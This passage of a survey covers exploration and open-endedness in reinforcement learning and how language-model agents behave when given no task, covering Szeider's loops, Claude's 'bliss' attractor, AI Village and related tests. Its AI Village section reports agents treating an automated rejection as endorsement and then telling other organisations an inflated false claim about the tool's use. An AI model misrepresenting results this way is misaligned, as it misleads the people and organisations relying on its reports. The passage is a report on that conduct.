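Instead of one policy, an agent can learn a whole set of behaviours. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, number the skills and pick one at random at the start of each episode. The policy receives the number z and acts accordingly. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state s and estimates which skill is running. The reward is

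r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With eight equally likely skills, a discriminator that is only guessing gives a reward of 0, and one that is certain and correct gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The skills therefore spread out into states where the discriminator can identify them.

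The full objective also rewards randomness within each skill:

F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

Here S, A and Z stand for the state, action and skill. The first term makes the skill identifiable from the states. The other two together equal H(A | S, Z), the unpredictability of the actions once the state and skill are known. A skill can act randomly and remain recognisable only if it stays in states far from those of the other skills. In a simple grid world, the best solution divides the squares evenly among the skills.

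On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, the method produced running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flips and falling over. Falling over counts as a success here because a discriminator can recognise it easily. A simulated ant learned to walk along many curved paths but did not learn to walk in a straight line. When Eysenbach and colleagues took the most useful skill for each of three robots and trained it further with an extrinsic reward, it learned the task faster than a policy starting from scratch. Their comparison does not count the training needed to learn the skills.

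### Exploring before anyone names a reward

None of these rewards guarantees that the agent will have learned enough for a task that someone sets later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem in which such a guarantee is possible. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes and records its states and actions but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records alone.

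For each state and time step, their algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of these policies and counts how often each action led from one state to another. These counts give estimated transition probabilities, which a standard planning method can combine with any reward. "Reward-free" here means without rewards from outside, since the algorithm generates its own temporary ones.

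With probability at least 1 − p, the resulting policies are within ε of the best possible total reward for any number of reward functions, after at most

K = c · [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

episodes of exploration. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward, p is the permitted chance of failure, c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and ι = log(SAH/(pε)).

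Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. Learning for a single known reward takes about SAH²/ε², so preparing for every reward takes up to S times as many. For the five-square corridor with three actions, ten steps per episode and ε at 0.1, these formulas give 750,000 and 150,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term of the upper bound gives 750 million. The second gives about 188 billion, although Jin and colleagues treat it as minor, because it becomes minor only when ε is far smaller. The theorem describes how the number of episodes grows but is of little use for estimating how many a particular task needs.

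*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says the dependence on H is poor because the algorithm learns to reach one state at a time. Later work reduced the H⁵ in the leading term to H³, according to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024).

The guarantee leaves out states that are very hard to reach. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million attempts, so the algorithm may ignore it. They set the cut-off at a probability of δ = ε/(2SH²). There are SH combinations of state and step, and ignoring each one lowers the expected reward by at most δH, so the total loss is at most ε/2. This argument works only because the reward at each step is at most 1, and ignoring a rare event would be a serious mistake if it could be catastrophic.

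The theorem also assumes a finite list of states, transition rules that stay the same from one episode to the next, and a reset after every H steps. Other researchers have since extended reward-free exploration to worlds with too many states to list. The reset is a bigger obstacle for persistent environments. In the corridor, an agent that enters the pit can't explore anything else unless someone puts it back. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the agent does while exploring, and the method requires it to visit every state it can reach with reasonable probability, including harmful ones.

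### Agents that choose goals and train on them

Jin and colleagues' planning phase still requires someone to specify the reward. Researchers call agents that do this themselves "autotelic". *HERAKLES* (2025) defines them as agents that generate, select and train on their own goals. In a typical version, the agent picks a goal, acts under a policy that takes the goal as an input, checks whether it succeeded, and updates the policy.

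The choice of goal matters a great deal, because an agent learns little from goals it has mastered or can never reach. A common solution is to measure learning progress again, this time for whole goals:

LP(g) = (success rate on g now) − (success rate on g earlier)

Suppose an agent's success rate has stayed at 98 per cent for opening a door and at 0 per cent for building a bridge, but has risen from 30 to 45 per cent for stacking boxes. The agent should practise stacking boxes, the only task at which it is improving. When that success rate levels off, the agent switches to another goal, and in this way it builds its own curriculum.

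This becomes impractical when there are too many goals to test one by one. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language-model agent that predicts its own learning progress and uses the predictions to choose goals. Language helps because practice on one goal can improve performance on others with similar descriptions. As goals get harder, a fixed set of low-level skills would eventually hold the agent back, so *HERAKLES* trains a high-level and a low-level policy together. Both try to move beyond the small, controlled settings in which earlier methods worked, but *MAGELLAN* describes scaling those methods to open-ended learning as still challenging.

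Nachkov and colleagues built an agent that chose its own tasks, but its experience did not change the underlying model, and nothing rewarded it for choosing well. They say that current pretrained models are not designed to choose tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy. If the agent had been rewarded for learning progress, it would soon have earned nothing for repeatedly writing programs that check for square numbers.

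## Training that keeps generating new challenges

An agent that practises whatever it is learning fastest will run out of things to practise once it has mastered everything in its world. Some researchers therefore design training that produces new challenges as the agent improves. They call a process open-ended if it could continue this way without limit. The term needs a careful definition because a random number generator also keeps producing new output, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

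### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer who watches a system's outputs one after another. The outputs could be game strategies, mazes or scientific papers. After seeing the first t outputs, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable:

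Novelty: for every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E is the average over any randomness in the system. The novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time t and requires that, for every later output, there is an even later one that is harder to predict from that knowledge. The learnability condition holds the output fixed and requires it to become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the earlier outputs.

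Suppose the outputs are papers and the error is T − t. A student who has read 10 papers has an error of 5 on the 15th and 10 on the 20th, so novelty holds. After 14 papers, the error on the 15th is 1, so learnability holds too. A student who keeps up with the reading always has an error of 1 on the next paper. An open-ended system therefore doesn't have to become increasingly bewildering to the people who follow it.

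How the observer measures error determines what counts as interesting. For example, a research student looks at a paper's method and ignores its font. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the measure without knowing the system, because otherwise the observer could ignore the system's outputs and find novelty in things the observer made up.

The noisy television that can trap a curious agent also fails this test. If it shows random static, the observer's predictions improve only until it has learned how often each shade appears. The expected error is then the same for every future frame, so the static doesn't meet the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and unrelated kind of noise, the outputs may stay surprising, but they don't meet the learnability condition because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

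Whether training on a finite game is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human experts because its training kept producing strategies that experts did not expect, and people who studied its play did better against it. An average player would eventually stop learning from such strategies. An observer who already knew perfect play, and judged each strategy by its win rate against that play, would find none of them novel.

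But a program learning a finite game can't pass the test forever. The game has a finite number of fixed strategies, so one of those the program produces must be the hardest for the observer to predict, and no later one can be harder. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by giving open-endedness a time horizon. They estimate a horizon of about a month for AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, because its novelty began to level off after that much training. A system can also pass the test while leaving much of its domain unexplored. Other researchers later beat reimplementations of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

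A growing body of culture is the best source of new challenges. To a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict and quantum mechanics is harder, but learning the earlier work helps with the later. The limit is memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of difficulty. Eventually the reader forgets what a derivative is and finds the article on the chain rule harder to follow. This violates learnability, which requires that earlier material help with later material. They argue that human technology remains open-ended for humans because people can compress what they know to fit in their collective memory.

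Under the definition, learning that never stops is also not necessarily open-ended. An agent could keep changing its policy forever by cycling through the same few strategies, and an observer would soon know them all. No finite experiment can show that a system will be open-ended forever, because both conditions begin with "for every".

### Novelty search and POET

Training can produce new behaviour by dropping the objective. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed, the software keeps an archive of past behaviours and selects individuals purely for how much their behaviour differs from those in the archive. For example, if a maze's exit lies just behind a wall, selecting the robots that finish closest to the exit produces a population of robots pressed against the wall. Under novelty search, stopping at the wall is soon no longer new, so the robots spread into other corridors,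 one of which may lead to the exit.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) report in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that novelty search worked in misleading mazes and on two-legged walking. But the maze never changes, which limits what the search can find. Their method, POET, changes the environment along with the agents.

POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It begins with flat ground and repeats three steps:

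1. It makes randomly altered copies of courses on which the paired walker scores at least 200. It discards a copy if the walker's score there is below 50, which suggests that the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests that it is too easy. It also favours courses unlike the ones it has seen. When the list is full, the oldest courses drop out.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

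Walkers gain points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling. They solve a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved, with five runs per course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

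The team also tried a conventional curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually made the course more like the target. With the same amount of computation, agents trained this way often solved the easier targets but fell well short on the hardest ones.

The exchange of walkers explains much of the difference. In each of three runs, POET tried about 19,000 times to replace a course's walker, and roughly half of the attempts succeeded. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a copy of it started training on a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat ground. After more training there, the upright walker scored 349, while the shuffling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When the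 team turned the exchanges off, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a method with no target of its own often has to be analysed after the fact. But the failures in runs without exchanges are good evidence that skills from one course helped on another.

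Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a person trying to predict its courses. Random changes make the courses novel, but each change is small, so a person can predict a course fairly well from its ancestors. The researchers expect POET to level off once its walkers can handle every possible terrain. The software does not allow gaps wider than 10 units or stumps taller than 5, which limits the supply of harder courses. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a later version of the work, reports that the original struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. POET invents the courses, but the goal on all of them is to walk forward.

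### Choosing a level by regret

POET relies on thresholds that its designers picked by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, object to this and to the computation that POET spends on testing courses it then throws away. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. One designs levels, another (the protagonist) is the agent they want to improve, and the third (the antagonist) attempts the same levels. The designer's reward is the regret:

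regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

where θ describes the level and U is the total reward that an agent earns there. The antagonist also tries to make the regret as large as possible, while the protagonist tries to make it small.

Suppose that an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, minus 0.01 for each step it takes, and nothing if it fails:

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
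|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Long maze | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Goal sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer that maximizes regret chooses the level with one wall, which is the easiest one that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist can walk around the wall in 25 steps, it scores 0.75 there and the regret falls to 0.05, so the long maze becomes the best choice. If the designer aimed only to make the protagonist fail, the sealed goal would serve as well as the long maze, but the protagonist would learn nothing from the sealed goal.

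Without the penalty for each step, the wall and the maze would both have had a regret of 1, and the designer would have had no reason to start with the easier level. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill, because true regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, and the antagonist only stands in for that policy. If neither agent can solve a maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for the sealed goal.

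Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per maze for each method. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at one difficult maze and 18 per cent at another. Agents trained against a designer rewarded only for making them fail succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts at the first maze and none at the second. Agents trained on random levels never solved either maze.

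Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach an equilibrium, in which the designer and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist minimizes its largest regret across all levels. They acknowledge that training may not converge to an equilibrium. If it does, and the protagonist performs as well as the antagonist on every level, regret is zero everywhere and no new level would increase the designer's reward. A grid of fixed size also has a finite number of layouts, so PAIRED can generate new challenges only for a limited time. It too depends on a reward for reaching a goal that people chose.

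### Opponents as a source of problems

Competition can create new challenges without a designer, because each time one side improves, the other faces a different problem. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. They identified six phases of strategy, each putting new pressure on the opposing team. For example, after hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles.

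These agents did have goals, because hiders received an extrinsic reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, but nobody specified the use of boxes and ramps. The reward probably explains why the behaviour looks so purposeful. A curious agent has little reason to finish a shelter once moving boxes has become familiar, whereas a hider needs the shelter to win. Baker and colleagues found that competition led to skills more relevant to humans than intrinsic rewards did, and found evidence that it may scale better as the environment becomes more complex.

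The six phases show novelty. To test learnability, we would also need to know whether people who had watched the first five phases could predict the sixth better than people who had watched only the first two or three. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness through human predictions like these, but they proposed their definition five years after the experiment.

In the longer run, the game itself is likely to limit what agents can learn. Wang and colleagues argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task, such as beating an opponent at Go, will produce an agent that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment must also change, eventually including its reward.

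### Language models that set the tasks

A language model can propose tasks in words, so designers don't have to describe every challenge as a list of gap widths or wall positions. It may also help identify interesting tasks, which measuring learning progress alone doesn't do. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues point out in *OMNI* that countless tasks are learnable but dull, such as minor variations on tasks the agent has already learned. They propose using a model of what people find interesting to choose among learnable tasks.

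An early system of this kind, *Voyager* (2023), used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. One part of the system proposed a task based on the agent's surroundings and possessions. Another wrote code to carry it out, and a critic checked the result. The system used the critic's feedback to retry failed tasks, and saved successful code in a library of skills that later programs could reuse. GPT-4 itself never changed, so everything the system learned was in this library.

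*Voyager*'s skills are learnable in Hughes and colleagues' sense, since later ones build on earlier ones, but their novelty is limited. *VoyagerVision* (2025) notes that the prompt for proposing tasks focused on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. An observer who knows Minecraft's crafting rules could predict much of that sequence before the run.

Nachkov and colleagues built an agent that sets its own tasks in a folder of files rather than in a game. It may also refine or replace a task the user gives it. Its prompt can become convoluted during long runs, so the software inserts short reminders before the important steps.

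The agent followed detailed instructions well. It could read a task from one file and write the answer to another. When the team asked it to find the program for an agent that answers users and predict the user's next question, it searched the folder, found the list of questions in the code and gave the right one. It did badly when instructions were vague, often because it gave up early or explored too little. It correctly answered questions about "the agent" in the files but failed when similar questions were about itself, apparently because it did not connect the code with its own operation.

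The tasks that Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose for itself were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to record each task along with the action and outcome. Even so, they do not pass the novelty test, because an observer who had seen many programming tutorials would find few of them surprising. Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that a model trained on a fixed set of data can't remain novel to an observer who can model the same data. They add that new material in the prompt could change this, if something outside the model checks which of its ideas are valid. Nachkov and colleagues' agent could check whether its code ran, but nothing checked whether a task was worth doing.

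SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, comes closer to having such a check. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) combined the agent with two copies of Gemini, the company's language model. One sets tasks that should be possible in the current situation, and the other watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts, so its underlying model changes as it learns, unlike *Voyager*'s.

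The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. At first, the agent reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. After several rounds, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players.

However, Gemini supplied both the training scores and the final scores, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what Gemini rewards. The scoring also penalises unnecessary actions, which may put people at a disadvantage. A run in which Gemini also set the tasks provides stronger evidence. People then guided the trained agent through the game step by step, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour.

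In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes. The tasks mainly involved navigating to something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop.

SIMA 2 shows that an agent can learn from tasks and scores that a model generates, but not that the tasks stay novel. The SIMA Team's statement that the agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly" therefore goes beyond the evidence. In ASKA, the researchers told Gemini to concentrate on skills that advance the game, and the game offers a limited number of things to build. Genie 3 can generate a far wider range of worlds, but the experiment used a fixed list of tasks.

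SIMA 2 also has a short memory and struggles with very long tasks, which would be serious handicaps in a persistent environment. Moufarek and Bolton say that EVE Online requires memory far beyond that of current models and planning over weeks, months or even years. Google DeepMind plans to start with an offline copy of the game, which is a sensible precaution but removes the thousands of players whose alliances and conflicts keep changing the live game. Unless the agents in the copy create comparable problems for one another, they may run out of new challenges much sooner than a human player would.

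## What language-model agents do when given no task

In *Voyager* and SIMA 2, the software prompted a language model for the next task whenever the agent needed one. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, let the six models he tested choose what to do next.

### A memory and an operator

In his loop, the model's final answer in each cycle was a private note to itself, and the software immediately called the model again with the note and the history so far. Every run had ten cycles. The agent could write, search and delete entries in a memory that lasted across cycles, and it could send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It could not run code or act on anything else.

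Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. The agent invented a project and worked on it in seven runs, ran experiments on itself in four, and theorised about its own nature in the other seven.

| Model | Temperature | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Theorised about itself | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
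| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One o3 agent decided to build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. Ants find good routes by leaving pheromones, chemical trails that attract other ants, and some algorithms copy this method. The agent proposed a negative pheromone to mark routes that fail. It wrote out an algorithm, analysed a version with two routes, and wrote a Python program to test the idea. Since it could not run the program, it traced the steps in words, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

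A Gemini agent tried to predict its own behaviour. After several exchanges with the operator, it stored a description of itself. It then predicted that it would begin cycle 9 by sending a message about predictability in complex systems, but it began by rereading the description. For its next test, it predicted only that its first action would use memory rather than send a message, which is much easier to get right.

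An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship stays the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, and then moved on to theories of consciousness. Near the end, it described its exchange with the operator as a game and asked about the "win condition". The operator replied that the game could not be infinite, because the operator was mortal, and the agent concluded that having few cycles made each one more meaningful.

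No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools, tried to continue past the end of its session or wrote unhappily about existing in separate cycles.

Szeider also asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). He then replaced the underlying model with each of the other five and asked again, so each model also rated the other models' histories as if they were its own. GPT-5, o3 and Grok gave their own histories 1, Opus gave 5.3 on average, and Gemini and Sonnet gave 8.3. Grok gave Sonnet's histories an average of 9.3. Overall, the raters agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23.

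In Szeider's figures, the three patterns appear to predict the ratings, at least for the most consistent models, although he concludes that they did not. Across all six raters, the histories of GPT-5 and o3, which only built projects, averaged about 3.2 and 2.5, while those of Opus, which only theorised, averaged 5.2. He does not claim that any of the models is conscious, and attributes the behaviour to training on human text.

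### What 18 short runs can show

The runs agree partly because of their settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at 0 the model picks the most likely one. Three runs with the same prompt at temperatures between 0 and 0.2 are therefore closer to one run repeated than to three independent samples. Low temperature can't fully explain the agreement, though, because Grok ran at 0 and produced all three patterns.

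The differences between models are probably real. If each run were equally likely to show any of the three patterns, a model would show the same pattern in all three runs one time in nine. Three of the six models did so, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But Szeider calls some of the models' behaviour deterministic, and three runs are too few to establish that. A model that builds projects 70 per cent of the time would still do so in all three runs about a third of the time.

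The operator's replies are a more serious problem. After the operator challenged the Opus agent's loose connection to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the agent moved from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. The operator told the Gemini agent that the exercise was meant to see what emerges when an agent is free. The three models that never built a project also sent the most messages. Agents that write about themselves may have more to ask, but talking to a person about what they are may also keep them on the subject.

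The prompt supports the same conclusion. It describes an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles and must choose what to explore, and it ends with "Enjoy!" An agent with that prompt, a memory and one correspondent has little to examine except its general knowledge and itself. The agents also could not choose to stop. The software passed each cycle's output to the next through a template for reflection and planning, so it is odd that Szeider describes the agents' reflecting and planning as spontaneous.

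No agent tried to escape or asked the operator for more tools, but there is about a 15 per cent chance that 18 runs would miss a behaviour that occurs in one run out of ten. The agents had no practical means of escaping but could have asked for tools, so the lack of requests is better evidence than the lack of escape attempts. Ten cycles may still be too few for an agent to encounter its limits.

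### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), which reports tests of its new models, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times in each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

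Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a process tends to reach from many starting points. The company says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the strangest part, the emoji and the silence, which therefore depended largely on neither copy being able to leave.

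Anthropic also found the state outside free conversation, within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests where the model had a task or a role. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a lighter check on 1,160 simulated conversations per model. Spiritual declarations were rare, with no clear change between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The two results are hard to compare because the scenarios and scoring differed.

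By April 2026, the pattern had changed. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, using variations on the prompt "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state in 32 per cent of its conversations, but models from the 4.5 generation onwards never did. Sonnet 4.6's conversations dwindled to exchanges of single emoji in 66 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.6's in 57 per cent. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55 per cent of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

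The topics also changed. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5 per cent of those between copies of Mythos Preview. But the most common topic for Mythos Preview, at 50 per cent, was uncertainty about its own experience, and its typical opening message asks the other copy what its experience is like. Different categories could have put many of those conversations under consciousness, so the topics may have changed less than it appears.

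Anthropic describes a general "lack of directedness" when the models have no outside objective. Some pairs invented a small task at first, but it faded within a few turns. But when a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", the model often responded with a serial story that ran for dozens of turns, with recurring animal characters and ceremonies at round numbers.

### AI Village

In AI Village, a project of the non-profit AI Digest, each agent has its own virtual computer, and the agents share a group chat, email and online documents. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports 15 agents running for four hours a day in June 2026. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

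The software gives each agent a prompt with its identity, its tools, its current goal, recent messages and a memory file. The agent takes one action at a time. After 40 actions, it adds to the file whatever it considers worth keeping. When the file grows too long, the agent replaces the text with a summary.

Agents in the Village usually receive goals that last one to three weeks, such as opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty or giving one another therapy. Every few weeks, they may choose their own. Kozobarich reports that these choices have ranged from philosophical conversations with humans to a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. The bot resembles the programming exercises that Nachkov and colleagues' agent set itself.

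These free periods are a poor baseline for how agents behave without a task, because agents enter them with memories of assigned projects and with other agents already talking in the chat. The software also reminds idle agents to get back to work, a feature the organisers added after some agents kept stopping early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once stopped 80 minutes before the end of a session. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, told the magazine Shaastra that the project is more like an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study, and the magazine notes that it is not a controlled experiment.

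The Village is better evidence about what happens when a goal has no clear end. In one case, the agents gained a way to ask humans to do things in the physical world, and the organisers encouraged them to think of uses for it. One agent suggested artwork visible from a satellite, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the plan included time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and activities timed for 24 time zones, and it collapsed because it had grown too large. Kozobarich observes that each addition made sense given the one before. The agents had no measure of success by which to judge that the plan was already big enough.

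### Newer models and an empty computer

Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, describes an informal test that nearly replicates Szeider's. He put Claude and Codex on separate clean computers and told each to decide for itself what to do. When an agent finished, the software restarted it, and it chose its next goal from what the previous round had left behind. Over 42 rounds, Claude kept extending Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and Codex kept working on a to-do list app. Ou started over from an empty machine several times, and each agent returned to the same project, though sometimes in a different programming language. Both ended up with code too tangled to maintain.

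Ou doesn't give the number of restarts, so it is hard to know how reliable the pattern is. His Claude agent built software every time, whereas none of the six Claude runs in Szeider's earlier study belonged to the project-building pattern. The models may have been different versions, but the agents also had different tools. Ou's agent had a computer to use, while Szeider's agents had only a memory and an operator, and wrote about themselves.

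The subject matter changed less. Szeider's Opus agent had also turned to the Game of Life, as an example of emergence, in which simple rules produce complex patterns. His Gemini agent chose emergence as its first topic, and his o3 agent began with emergent behaviour in ants. These are the three runs he describes in detail, so they may not be typical, but it is striking that all three agents took up emergence when they could have chosen any topic.

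*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) placed the text of conversations on set topics on a numerical map and found that conversations between copies of the same model tended to end up in a region particular to that model. When two different models talked, each usually moved towards the other's region. On a measure of how strongly a model was pulled by its partner, Claude Haiku scored 0.266, the lowest of the models, and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.665. A model's default behaviour can therefore be quite stable among copies of itself but still change when it interacts with other models.

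Commercial agents may be much more restricted when idle. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts working when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. No one assigns it a task, but the software supplies routines for inspection and self-improvement, along with a policy that forbids payments, publishing and destructive changes. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence of the underlying model's defaults.

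### Explaining the defaults

One explanation is that a model without a task defaults to whatever was common in its training text. A to-do app is a standard beginner's project, so Ou thinks Codex's choice reflects how many tutorials contain one. He finds this less convincing for the Game of Life, which is well known but far from the most common exercise. The explanation also doesn't account well for why models differ so much, since developers probably draw on much of the same internet. It may better explain why several models choose emergence as a subject than why only some choose themselves.

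The differences could come from character training, in which a developer takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further to respond in a particular manner. Bowman and Fish, two Anthropic researchers interviewed in *Claude Finds God*, favour a version of this explanation. Bowman suggests that Claude models learn from this training to take conversations in a warm, curious direction. The disappearance of the bliss state in the 4.5 generation fits this explanation, but Bowman warns that successive Claude models also differ in their original training text, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if Anthropic had trained it how to answer them. If he is right, what a newer model writes about its own experience may reflect that training more than any general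 tendency.

The wording of the prompt seems to affect Claude's conversations less than one might expect. Fish tried to lead the models as little as possible and found the same progression. Bowman tried to provoke the dark, prophetic conversations that other people had posted online and got almost none. In Ou's test, by contrast, a small addition had a large effect: he told Claude to spend about 80 per cent of its effort improving existing work and 20 per cent exploring. With this guideline, Claude moved on to more advanced mathematics, including simulations in continuous space, whereas without it the agent added one shallow feature after another to the Game of Life. This was a single comparison, and the guideline changed how Claude worked but not its subject.

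The last explanation is feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a bias too small to notice in one reply can grow when a model keeps building on its own output. As an invented example, suppose the odds that a conversation is on some theme start at 1 to 99 and rise by a fifth with each turn. The chance is below 4 per cent after seven turns but reaches about 71 per cent after 30. A short test could therefore miss a tendency that dominates a long one.

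Agents' notes can also feed errors back into their later work. The agents in AI Village offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking people's eligibility for benefits, and received a polite rejection that was probably automated. According to Kozobarich, they recorded the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

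Simple amplification doesn't explain everything. Fish points out that it should have produced ever deeper philosophy, but the conversations moved from philosophy to ecstasy and then to near silence. Amplification also can't explain where the original bias came from, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations.

An experiment could separate the four by changing one thing at a time:

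| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The original text, with the same character training | Agents' choices change with the text |
| Character training | The character training, with the same original text | Agents' choices change with the character |
| Prompt wording | Replace the invitation to explore with a plain notice that no task is waiting | Exploration and self-study become less common in every model |
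| Feedback from notes | Erase the history and notes after each cycle, or exchange them between models | Erasing them stops the drift, and exchanging them makes agents continue in the other model's style |

Two sets of text, two characters, two prompts and three treatments of the notes make 24 combinations. Running each one 50 times would take 1,200 runs, at a temperature high enough for the runs to differ. The experiment should leave out the operator, let agents stop at any time, and have readers classify the transcripts without knowing which model wrote them. Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so the first two rows would require a developer's help or smaller open models.

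Exchanging notes would take far fewer resources, and Szeider has already done half of the experiment. He had a new model take over each finished history, asked it to rate its experience, and then ended the run. Ten more cycles would have shown whether Grok, which rated its experience highly after reading Sonnet's history, would also have behaved like Sonnet.

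## How groups of agents form roles, customs and shared records

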